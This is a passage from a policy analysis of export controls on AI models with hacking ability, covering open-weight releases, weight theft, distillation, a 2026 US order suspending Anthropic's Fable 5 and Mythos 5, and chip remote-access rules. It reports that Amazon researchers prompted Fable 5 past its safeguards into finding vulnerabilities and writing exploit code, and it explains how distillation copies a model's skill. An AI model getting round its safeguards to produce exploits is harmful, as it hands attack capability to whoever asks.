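The second row is an inference, since the ministry has not explained how the exclusion would apply to a model published after the list takes effect. The third row could change depending on why Moonshot retrained the model. If the private version was trained to find flaws in the bank's software, it could also fall under the vulnerability-discovery entry. If it was trained to write malware for testing the bank's defences, exporting it could be illegal. Moonshot might avoid needing a permit by publishing the retrained version too, although the bank would probably object if the weights reflected its private data.

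The retrained model would need a permit to go to one bank whose identity and purpose officials can check, while the original could go to everyone, including criminals, with permission that the ministry describes as nearly immediate. The Diffusion Rule would likewise have controlled a large closed model sent to the bank but not the same model once published. This is backwards for preventing attacks, because publication spreads a hacking ability more than almost any private sale does.

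Beijing also has reason to make publication easy because Chinese developers publish weights partly to win users abroad. Zixuan Li, director of product at the Chinese company Z.ai, said in November 2025 that it was "necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", Lawfare reported in July. With automatic permission, the government at least knows who is about to publish what. But unless officials can pause the process to test a model, they will have no chance to stop a dangerous release.

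### Stolen weights

An export control makes it illegal to transfer model weights without a license, but it does not physically prevent anyone from copying the file. The legal risk matters to a company with lawyers and assets, but much less to a foreign intelligence service. The control may also give a state that can no longer buy a model more reason to steal it.

A government that restricts weights should therefore also require the developer to protect them. The developer can limit how many employees can copy the weights, keep them encrypted when not in use, and cap how fast data can leave the computers that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, the 1.4-terabyte file would take about 13 days to transfer instead of 19 minutes, which gives the security team time to notice. A cap on network traffic does not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a hard drive, and it helps less if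 the thief can compress the file.

Every licensed installation abroad adds another place where the weights could be stolen. This supports the Chinese draft's distinction between the developer's own overseas cloud and a client's servers. The developer decides who can access the weights on its own cloud, but it has to rely on the client's security when they are on the client's servers, so a licence should include conditions on storage and inspection.

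A government may not learn that model weights were stolen until long after the theft, because another state that steals them can run them on isolated machines where the developer can't see how they are used. The first sign might be an attack that no public model could have carried out, or a foreign product that resembles the stolen model too closely.

### Distillation

A competitor can also copy much of a model's skill by distillation, without having its weights. The competitor sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own weaker model to give similar ones. If the weaker model gives the answer *y* to a question *x* with probability *q*(*y*|*x*), training reduces the average of −log *q*(*y*|*x*) over the collected pairs, which makes the weaker model more likely to give the stronger model's answers.

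This takes little computation once the weaker model exists. A million answers of 5,000 tokens each come to 5 billion tokens. Training a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token on those answers takes about 1.5 × 10^22 operations by the 6*ND* estimate, less than a six-thousandth of the 10^26 threshold.

A licence requirement for weights does not prevent distillation, because distillation does not require transferring them. The National Security Policy Center wrote in July 2025 that distillation and open-weight models fell outside any licensing regime. The Chinese draft does not prevent distillation either, since foreign companies could query a restricted Chinese model through its API.

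Distillation is a limited way to copy hacking skill because the weaker model can learn only from the stronger model's answers, and safeguards on a hosted model block many requests for exploits. But a competitor can still collect answers about programming, debugging and planning long tasks, which all help with hacking, and later train its model to write exploits. The provider can look for accounts that send unusually many systematic questions, but a competitor can spread its questions over many accounts.

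Anthropic has called for action against large-scale copying of models, tighter chip controls, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Examining Anthropic’s proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that some US officials went further and suggested restricting Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. That would punish the companies involved, but attackers could still download the models. Preserving lead time would require stopping the copying before the copied model is released.

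### Where a government can still act

Joe Khawam, who was a State Department lawyer for more than ten years according to his Just Security biography, considered the same problem after the June directive in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026). He accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints", meaning steps that most users must go through and that a government can reach. This rules out requiring a licence to download a public file, since anyone can get a copy from someone else.

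A developer can withhold a model's weights only until it publishes them. Kimi K3's weights were released 11 days after the announcement, according to a Lawfare article on the open-weight debate. That would have been enough time for a short series of range tests if testers had been ready. A longer gap between a model's launch as a hosted service and the release of its weights would also reveal how people misuse the model while the developer can still close accounts. Only China's government could have required such a gap for Kimi K3, so other countries would have needed its cooperation.

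After a model's weights are published, the remaining chokepoint is the computing power needed to run it. Holding the 1.4-terabyte file in memory would take at least eight chips with 192 gigabytes each, so most people would have to rent the hardware or pay a company that hosts the model. That company can watch for attacks and close accounts, even though it did not build the model. Smaller models weaken this chokepoint because an attacker can run them at home on cheaper machines.

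Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recommends combining several such measures, including thresholds on training compute and limits on access to inference (running a trained model). It argues that people will get around any single point of control. For an open-weight hacking model, a test before release could delay publication and checks by hosting companies could make later misuse harder, but neither would stop a state that has its own chips and a copy of the weights.

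### The case for leaving weights open

Many people who accept that open-weight models can help attackers still oppose restricting them. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that defensive tools spread more widely when open and proprietary models compete. Mishcon de Reya points to authorised security testing and the analysis of sensitive data as uses for open-weight models. A penetration tester may find that a hosted model refuses the job, and a hospital may not be allowed to send its records to an outside provider. Both can run an open-weight model on their own computers instead.

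A Just Security article on American technological power warns that shutting down American open-weight development would probably fail to slow China and would push the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Most governments, universities and small companies can't afford to develop their own models, so they will build on whatever they can download. For example, Z.ai released the open-weight GLM-5.2 the day after the US directive of June, as a Lawfare article critical of American policy notes. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it was available to the foreign customers who had just lost access to Fable 5.

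Another Just Security article argues that a control on open models would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloads them, which would end open access. The control would also do little about misuse inside the country. This is a strong objection to licensing downloads but a weaker one to testing models before release, which would affect a few developers and not users.

Companies on both sides have money at stake. Nvidia, which sells the chips that run open models, signed a letter against broad restrictions on them, as did Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with open ones. Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's security concerns credible but warns that restricting access may favour large AI companies. The Tech Policy Press article calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers,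 like those of closed models, should have to reduce foreseeable risks.

The case for restricting publication is strongest when a model can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can, because publishing it would immediately give every attacker that ability and end defenders' lead time. The 2024 American study also looked for risks specific to open weights. It reached its conclusion before any model could break into a simulated company network, so a government applying its method today could reach a different conclusion about a particular model.

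In the United States, requiring a licence to publish weights would also face a constitutional challenge. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment's protection of free speech probably does not cover weights, but that restricting their open release would be a prior restraint, an order that stops publication in advance. American courts are reluctant to allow such orders. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) says it is unclear whether weights are speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system either way.

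Such protections usually include clear standards, a short deadline for officials and quick court review. They would also have practical benefits in a control on hacking models. A developer would know which tests its model had to pass, and officials could not delay a release for months while an equivalent model appeared elsewhere.

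## Restricting foreign access to hosted models

A government can keep foreigners from using a hosted model only by controlling who has access, because the weights never leave the provider's servers. In June 2026, the United States ordered Anthropic to block foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied within hours, but only by cutting off Americans as well, and lawyers still dispute whether export law allowed the order.

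### Three days on the market

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners for defensive work. A week earlier, the president had issued an executive order on a voluntary scheme for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that the White House disclaimed mandatory licensing at the time.

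At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before exporting either model or letting any foreign person use it. This applied even to foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own staff. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), officials did not detail their security concern in the letter and gave only verbal evidence for it. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its other models running.

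### What officials feared

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). S&P Global (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns with the White House before the letter went out.

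Accounts of what happened next conflict. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. He also said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up minor, already known flaws. It argued that if the whole industry had to recall products over such findings, nearly all new releases would stop. It also objected to the procedure. The company accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a transparent and fair process that is set out in statute and based on technical facts.

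In later tests by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including its older Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had a great deal of money at stake, but a security researcher also played down Amazon's findings after reviewing them. The R Street Institute quotes her as saying that the Amazon team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

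Officials may have had another reason for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that they also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic says nobody raised this with the company. If the report is right, the Amazon jailbreak was only part of the problem, and fixing Fable 5's filters would not have solved the rest.

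Dilyn Loveless, an export lawyer, makes the case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, calling a fast, sweeping suspension the conservative choice because it stops the export first and settles the technical merits afterward. This argument has some force. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 behind a set of filters, so a jailbreak that defeated all the filters would have given the public one of the best hacking models in existence. On a Friday evening, officials could not have known how far the Amazon method could be extended. But stopping first is easiest to defend when the stop is brief and affects few people, and this one cut off every user for more than two weeks.

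### How the order ended

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter allowing certain partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 without a licence. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes his finding that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for those partners. The original order had barred some of Anthropic's own employees from using both models. The second letter fixed this obvious fault only in part, because Fable 5, the model with the reported jailbreak, stayed under the licence requirement.

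Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic passed those requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

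Anthropic made four commitments to the government as well:

- to give officials earlier access to major new models and their safeguards, with staff to help test them;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide people and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry and contribute tests and tools to it.

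Some of Anthropic's commitments continued earlier work, and the company does not say that any of them was a condition for lifting the restrictions. It reports that CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards too, the new classifier can't fully explain why the government changed its mind. Officials may have learned that the jailbreak was less serious than they had feared, or valued the commitments more than the new classifier.

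In July, members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee asked Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, how the decision had been made. He said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call," according to S&P Global. He added that CAISI, not BIS, did such assessments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler said an is-informed letter did not need their formal approval. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for every foreign person's access to Fable 5 without outside approval, even though the three departments would have reviewed an application for a single foreign bank.

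Secrecy made the order harder to judge. BIS has often used is-informed letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that public rules often follow such letters, but none followed this time. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. The administration also reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar hacking skills. Some observers suspected retaliation, which outsiders could have tested if the government had published its reason for the order.

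### The argument that a prompt is an export

Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use export law against the mere use of a model. Commerce cited two sources of authority, as Mayer Brown sets out. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the EAR, that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other is an EAR rule that lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence when an item might be diverted to military intelligence services in China, Russia and certain other countries. Neither mentions people asking a hosted model questions. To cover them, the government needs four statements to be true:

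1. The model is an item that BIS can control.
2. Letting someone use the model is a "release" of it.
3. A release to a foreign person is an export, even inside the United States.
4. A rule about military intelligence in a few countries can justify a licence requirement for everyone.

**The model as an item.** Commerce had previously tried to control model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it had never treated a whole model as controlled technology. Under the EAR's definition, technology has to be required for some other item, and Commerce's letter did not name that item. According to both Rozenshtein and the Harvard Law Review essay, giving someone the weights probably counts as releasing technology. Even if that is right, Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would have affected only the foreign employees who handle the files and given the government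 no power over ordinary users.

Anthropic could also have argued that the EAR exempt software that is already widely disseminated. The Harvard essay considers this argument plausible, but it looks weaker for a hosted model than for a downloadable program, because none of the millions of people who had used Fable 5 had obtained a copy.

The weakest step is treating use of a hosted model as a release of technology. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS took the view that using software over the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those opinions since, and BIS still had them on its website when it restricted Fable 5. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that a release has to reveal the technology. Seeing an item briefly does not necessarily do so, and potential access does not count.

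The treatment of object code is an even bigger problem for the government. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. The EAR's definition of a deemed export covers source code but expressly excludes object code. A company can therefore give a foreign colleague in the United States a working program in object code without making a deemed export. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question gets much less, because the program stays on Anthropic's servers.

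BIS could withdraw its advisory opinions, since it wrote them. But changing the definitions of "release" and "deemed export" would normally take a new rule, because they are in its regulations.

The government has a strong legal basis for treating release to a foreign person as an export, because the deemed-export rule is old and Congress appears to have accepted it. But whether a deemed export needs a licence usually depends on the country it is deemed to go to. The June order made no distinction between countries, so a Canadian customer needed the same permission as a Russian one.

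Commerce did not explain which military-intelligence uses it had in mind when it restricted access for all foreign customers. The best argument for doing so is that an intelligence service can pose as any foreign customer, so BIS has to check them all. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking skills give this fear a factual basis, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on those grounds. The argument would also justify restricting Americans, which the order did not do, because a foreign service could just as well borrow an American's password or buy access from an American reseller.

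The interim-control provision may be a better basis for a worldwide order because it is not tied to particular countries. But it would not support the claim that using a model is a release, and a court that rejected that claim would not need to decide the other issues.

### Two ways to rescue the argument

Commerce might argue that access to a hosted model amounts to release of the technology, because a foreign company could copy much of it through distillation without seeing the weights. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese laboratories do this.

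The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code. A skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from object code, yet the EAR do not treat object code as source code. It is hard to see why laborious extraction should create a controlled release for a model when it doesn't for a program. Distillation also requires answers in bulk, while the order covered even a person's first question. Some members of Congress prefer a narrower approach to copying. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes an October proposal to have the National Institute of Standards and Technology help companies counter it.

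Rozenshtein suggests another way the EAR could apply. The regulations control the information needed to develop or use certain items, including some equipment and software for cyberattacks. If a model explains how to build such software, its answer may itself be controlled technology. The provider has clearly released the answer to the user, so this argument doesn't depend on whether the user received the model.

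This is the better of the two arguments, but it supports a much narrower control, because most answers have nothing to do with cyberattacks. The June letter named the models, not any class of answers, and users have at most potential access to an answer the model has not yet written. To justify cutting off all use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not reliably block the controlled answers. Rozenshtein points out that the two sides disagreed about this. CAISI's tests, as Anthropic reports them, support the company's position.

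### One prompt from Boston

Suppose a German software engineer works in Boston on a temporary visa. She pastes 200 lines of her employer's code into Fable 5 and asks it to find and fix any flaws. The model runs on a server in the United States and sends back a short explanation and a dozen corrected lines.

Under the June order, Anthropic needed a licence to answer her. She was neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, so her use of the model counted as an export to Germany. If she had received a green card the week before, Anthropic would not have needed a licence. She could also have got the same information by asking an American colleague to send the prompt and read her the reply. The order probably did not cover this, because it controlled access to the model.

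Under BIS's older approach, by contrast, Anthropic made no deemed export. It released no technology to her, because she saw none of the model's weights, source code or design.

The distillation argument barely changes that, because one answer is a tiny part of what a competitor would need, and she is using it to repair a program.

If outputs can be technology, whether she needs a licence depends on what the reply contains. Twelve corrected lines of code are not information for building intrusion software. If the model also wrote an exploit to prove that the flaw was real and explained how it worked, that explanation could fall under the technology entry described earlier. Her employer's purpose might still bring it within the exclusion for vulnerability disclosure. If it does not, the licence exception ACE should cover a private recipient in a country outside the restricted groups, such as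 Germany. She would need a licence only under the reading of the law that Commerce adopted in June.

ACE would not be available for an Iranian engineer in the same office, so explaining an exploit to that engineer could require a licence unless an exclusion applied. A control on outputs would therefore separate dangerous cases from harmless ones better than the June order did. But before replying, Anthropic would have to classify each answer, work out the user's nationality and judge the purpose of the request.

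If the German engineer sent her prompt from Munich, the deemed-export rule would not apply, because it covers releases inside the United States. The government would have to show that the model's answer was itself controlled, since only the answer would leave the country.

### What nationality screening would take

A provider usually knows a customer's internet address, billing country and email address. These indicate where someone is, or claims to be, but not their citizenship. A provider relying on them could mistake a German in Boston for an American, or an American on holiday in Munich for a German.

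To apply the June order precisely, Anthropic would have had to see a passport or similar document from every user, plus proof of status from foreign citizens who were permanent residents. It would also have had to confirm that the documents belonged to the person using the model. If a provider had 100 million users and each check cost a dollar, it would spend $100 million. If 60 million of those users were entitled to use the model and the checks wrongly rejected 1 per cent of them, it would turn away 600,000 people.

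Business customers are even harder to screen. One company account may serve thousands of employees, and many firms build their own products on a model through an API. The provider has no direct contact with the people who use those products, so it would have to rely on its customers to screen them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal checks on users' nationality.

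The people most worth excluding would find it easiest to get around the checks. An intelligence service can obtain a genuine passport from another country, hire an American or buy access from a reseller, while a student or a small foreign company can't easily do any of these. Screening would therefore keep out many harmless users and some criminals, but it would not reliably keep out the military intelligence services that Commerce cited as its reason.

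A further difficulty, according to Reddie, is that regulating use leaves providers to judge their customers and watch for suspicious activity, even though they have a commercial interest in keeping those customers. A government that relies on providers needs to say how much checking is enough. Otherwise, a cautious company will shut everyone out, as Anthropic did, while a less cautious one may check very little.

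### Narrower designs

The United States could have restricted the models in several narrower ways. A useful test of each is whether it would affect the Boston engineer, since a good control should leave users like her alone.

| Design | Effect on the engineer in Boston | Easiest way round it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Loses access | An American colleague or reseller | Use may not be a release |
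| Block on named countries | None | Hiding one's location | Use may not be a release |
| Identity checks for risky tasks | Checked only if she needs exploits | Stolen or borrowed accounts | BIS may lack power to impose them |
| Temporary limit on security tasks | Has to use a weaker model for repairs | Jailbreaks | BIS may lack power to impose it |
| Published control category | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Use may not be a release |
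| New statute | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Possible free-speech challenge |

A block on named countries would have matched the military-intelligence rule far better than a worldwide order. A provider can refuse connections and payment cards from a list of countries within hours, without disrupting service for customers elsewhere. Neither the block nor the June order would stop a capable state, for the same reasons. The block would mostly hinder less organised attackers in those countries.

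Identity checks make more sense if they depend on the task. Anyone could use the model to write a payroll program or install a patch, but someone who wanted a working exploit would have to show who they were and whose systems they were testing. The provider would check thousands of people instead of millions. It would also ask whether they had permission to test those systems, which is a better indicator of danger than their nationality.

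The government could also restrict a function for a short time. When it learned of the Amazon report, it could have pressed Anthropic to send all security requests to an older model for a week while CAISI ran its tests. Defenders would have lost some help, but this would not have affected people using Fable 5 for legal research or accounting. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the United States lacks proportionate remedies like this and a standard process for evaluating models. Officials may have tried something similar, since Sacks says they asked for a fix first. If BIS has any power over access, it could have given that request legal force by requiring a licence only for access without an agreed filter.

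Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the Commerce Control List. BIS could publish a description there of the technical features that worry it, and every developer whose model had those features would face the same requirement. This would address the complaint that Commerce had singled out one company. To write the description, BIS would have to decide what it is trying to prevent. Hoefer distinguishes between controlling a model because it adds to what attackers can already do and controlling it because it has a sensitive ability, however common that ability is. Anthropic's defence works only under the first approach. The second is easier to administer and lets officials act before an ability spreads, but it could cover nearly every leading model. Commerce never said which approach it had taken in June.

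Other existing laws would not have given the government a stronger legal basis. The Treasury already uses the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to restrict some cloud services as part of its sanctions on Russia. The Act covers more kinds of dealings with foreigners than the EAR do, but it does not let the president restrict "informational materials", which may include a model's answers. An earlier emergency order on foreign threats to American information technology concerns imports, so it is poorly suited to restricting foreign access to an American model.

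Only Congress can settle the matter cleanly. Days before the letter, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. A statute like this could name the agency that decides, the tests it must use, its deadline and the company's right to challenge the decision. It need not depend on anyone's nationality, since a model that is too dangerous for a foreigner in the United States may well be too dangerous for an American criminal.

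Restricting access too tightly also has drawbacks. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* warns that strict American controls encourage foreign buyers to switch suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives, even inferior ones. Even an 18-day loss of service gives customers cut off without notice a lasting reason to keep a second supplier. CEPA reports that the episode angered Europeans and hurt cyber defenders. China's October draft, by contrast, leaves foreigners free to use Chinese models through an API.

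### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose startup that builds AI tools for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026). Legion has employees in Canada, so the order would have affected it even if Anthropic could have separated foreign users from American ones. The company claimed that each day without Fable 5 was eroding its ability to survive, TechSpot reports. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction to block its enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026).

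Its main claim is that Commerce went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, which directly raises the question of whether using a hosted model is an export. It also argues that the order breached the emergency powers statute's protection for informational materials. That claim looks weaker, because Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act, which has no such protection.

The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, and no ruling in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* had become public by early December 2026. The government can argue that the court has nothing left to cancel, and Legion can reply that BIS could send another letter at any time. Kessler's testimony to Congress supports that reply, because he said companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary scheme. If the court dismisses the case because the controls have ended,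 the next company to receive such a letter will face the same uncertainty and will probably have to comply before any judge can rule.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that predates the June order, would let BIS control remote access to items as well as their export. According to Congress Docket's *Remote Access Security Act*, the bill's definition of remote access begins with access by a foreign person, through a network connection, to an item under US jurisdiction. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a version introduced by two Republicans and two Democrats, according to the US Senate's *Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

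The bill is evidence against the legal basis for the June order, because Congress would hardly need to give BIS a power it already had. The Senate sponsor, Dave McCormick, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use advanced American chips remotely to train models (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2025). A sponsor has an interest in describing a gap for his bill to fill, and legislators sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt, but his view agrees with what BIS had told companies for more than a decade.

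If the bill became law, the government would no longer have to argue that use counts as a release. It would still have to show that a hosted model is a controllable item and give a lawful reason for restricting each group of users. The definition depends on who is using the item, so a control based on it could still cover the engineer in Boston.

In December, Congress was close to acting on part of the problem. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported on 3 December that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip bills to the annual defence bill. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), the package includes language, supported by McCormick, on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Those provisions concern renting chips, so they would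 not settle whether Anthropic needs a licence to answer a foreigner's question.

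## Restricting the computing power behind offensive AI

Export controls on chips can delay the training of the next hacking model, but they do very little to stop attacks that use existing models. Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of advanced chips for months, while an attack may take a handful for less than a day. In November 2026, the United States extended its chip controls to cover Chinese companies that rent large amounts of computing power in other countries.

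### Training compute and attack compute

Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens takes about 6*ND* operations, as in the earlier estimate. Running the finished model takes only about 2*N* operations per token, because the computer no longer has to work out how to adjust each parameter. An attack that uses *T* tokens therefore takes about 2*NT* operations. Training takes about 3*D*/*T* times as many operations as the attack, whatever the model's size.

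Suppose the earlier example model, which uses 500 billion parameters per token, carries out an attack that takes 100 million tokens, counting everything it reads and writes. The attack needs 10^20 operations, about a millionth of the 10^26 used in training. A thousand attempts would need a thousandth of the training total. Long contexts add to the work and reusing stored results reduces it, but neither is likely to change the comparison much.

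The difference in hardware is just as large. Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If training achieves 40 per cent of that speed, a developer needs about 33,000 H100s to complete 10^26 operations in 90 days. An attacker with a copy of Kimi K3 needs about eight newer chips to hold the weights. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a November rental price of $7.19 an hour for Nvidia's B300, so eight would cost about $1,400 a day, which many criminal groups can afford.

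### The rule of 19 November 2026

American law already required a licence to send advanced chips to companies based in China, even if the chips went to a third country. But BIS had long held that the EAR did not cover cloud computing, and this exempted rented chips too, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese developer could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally buy. The release of Kimi K3 drew attention to this gap, and by August a US agency was mapping the rentals, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

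The new rule controls the chips but not the rental of computing power. Anyone who exports, reexports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in country group D:5, the arms-embargo group that includes China. If a data centre abroad later starts serving such a company, its owner or operator may then need a licence.

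This gives the rule a firmer legal basis than the June order against Anthropic. A chip is clearly an item, and the EAR already treat a change in its use or user within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS doesn't have to argue that a remote customer has received anything. But BIS also makes some claims about whether earlier rentals were legal that the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls contestable.

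The Bureau of Industry and Security lists cyber-espionage and "targeted cyber-disruption" among its reasons for the licence requirement, but the requirement does not depend on whether a model can hack. The only use it exempts by name is commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops. Officials review other applications case by case.

The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on. This applies even if no Chinese company is involved. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the required monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

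The rule requires chip exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct or indirect ownership from Macau or a D:5 country. It also makes it harder for some factories and packaging companies to show that an advanced chip is not a controlled AI chip. Without this change, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia's chips might have its own designs made abroad.

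### How much computing power is significant

The threshold is an "aggregate TPP" of 12 million. A chip's TPP, or total processing performance, is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 (990 × 16), so a customer crosses the threshold at about 760 H100s. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a customer crosses it at 334 B200s.

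At 16 bits per operation, 12 million TPP is a peak speed of 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second. The table assumes that training achieves 40 per cent of that speed and running a model achieves 10 per cent.

| Task | Operations | Time needed at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| Making 1,000 attacks of 100 million tokens each | 10^23 | 15 days |
| Training on a million answers from a stronger model | 1.5 × 10^22 | 14 hours |
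| Making one such attack | 10^20 | 22 minutes |

A company that stays just under the threshold can't train a leading model from scratch in any useful time, but it could run more than 60 attacks a day, so the threshold is far too high to restrict them.

Splitting the work between sites also helps attackers more than developers. The rule adds together the computing power at "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describes as sites networked to share resources and balance workloads as one system. A large training run usually needs its chips to exchange results constantly, so its sites would probably count as linked, but attacks on different companies can run on unconnected machines.

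### One customer in Johor

Suppose a Malaysian operator rents 600 H100s in Johor to the Singapore subsidiary of a software company in Hangzhou. The subsidiary's location doesn't matter, because its ultimate parent is in China. But 600 H100s provide about 9.5 million TPP, which is too little to count as significant computing power, so this part of the rule doesn't apply.

The subsidiary then asks for 200 more. The total would be about 12.6 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence before it makes the change. It still needs one if it puts the extra chips in a second building but runs both sites as one system. If the subsidiary used the chips only to recommend products to shoppers, the operator would not need a licence under this part of the rule.

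If the customer had already been renting all 800 chips before the rule came out, the operator would have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the operator wants to import new chips, the supplier needs a licence whoever the final customer is, because Malaysia is one of the five countries.

These calculations are easy once the operator knows who its customer is, but a local reseller may sign the contract and run the chips for someone else. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in Johor on behalf of the Chinese company Alibaba. The rule covers indirect access, so an operator can't safely rely on the name on the contract. In late November, Malaysia's government was preparing an advisory for data centres.

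### Early evidence of delay

Moonshot expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses overseas computing power entirely, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. It might keep some access, because officials can grant licences and smaller rentals don't need them.

Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to 12 would give defenders only three more months of lead time on average, if each release matched what closed models could do four months earlier and no other developer published a better model in between. The best open-weight model would be four to ten months behind with releases every six months, or seven on average, and four to 16 months behind with releases every 12 months, or ten on average. Defenders would gain less if other developers published better models between releases, and more if the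 lack of chips also made each new Moonshot model weaker.

The cause of Z.ai's delay is less clear. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about three trillion parameters, in November. One of the newspaper's sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' better safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into 2027. If the source is right, safeguards against copying hosted models were already slowing a Chinese developer before the rule took effect.

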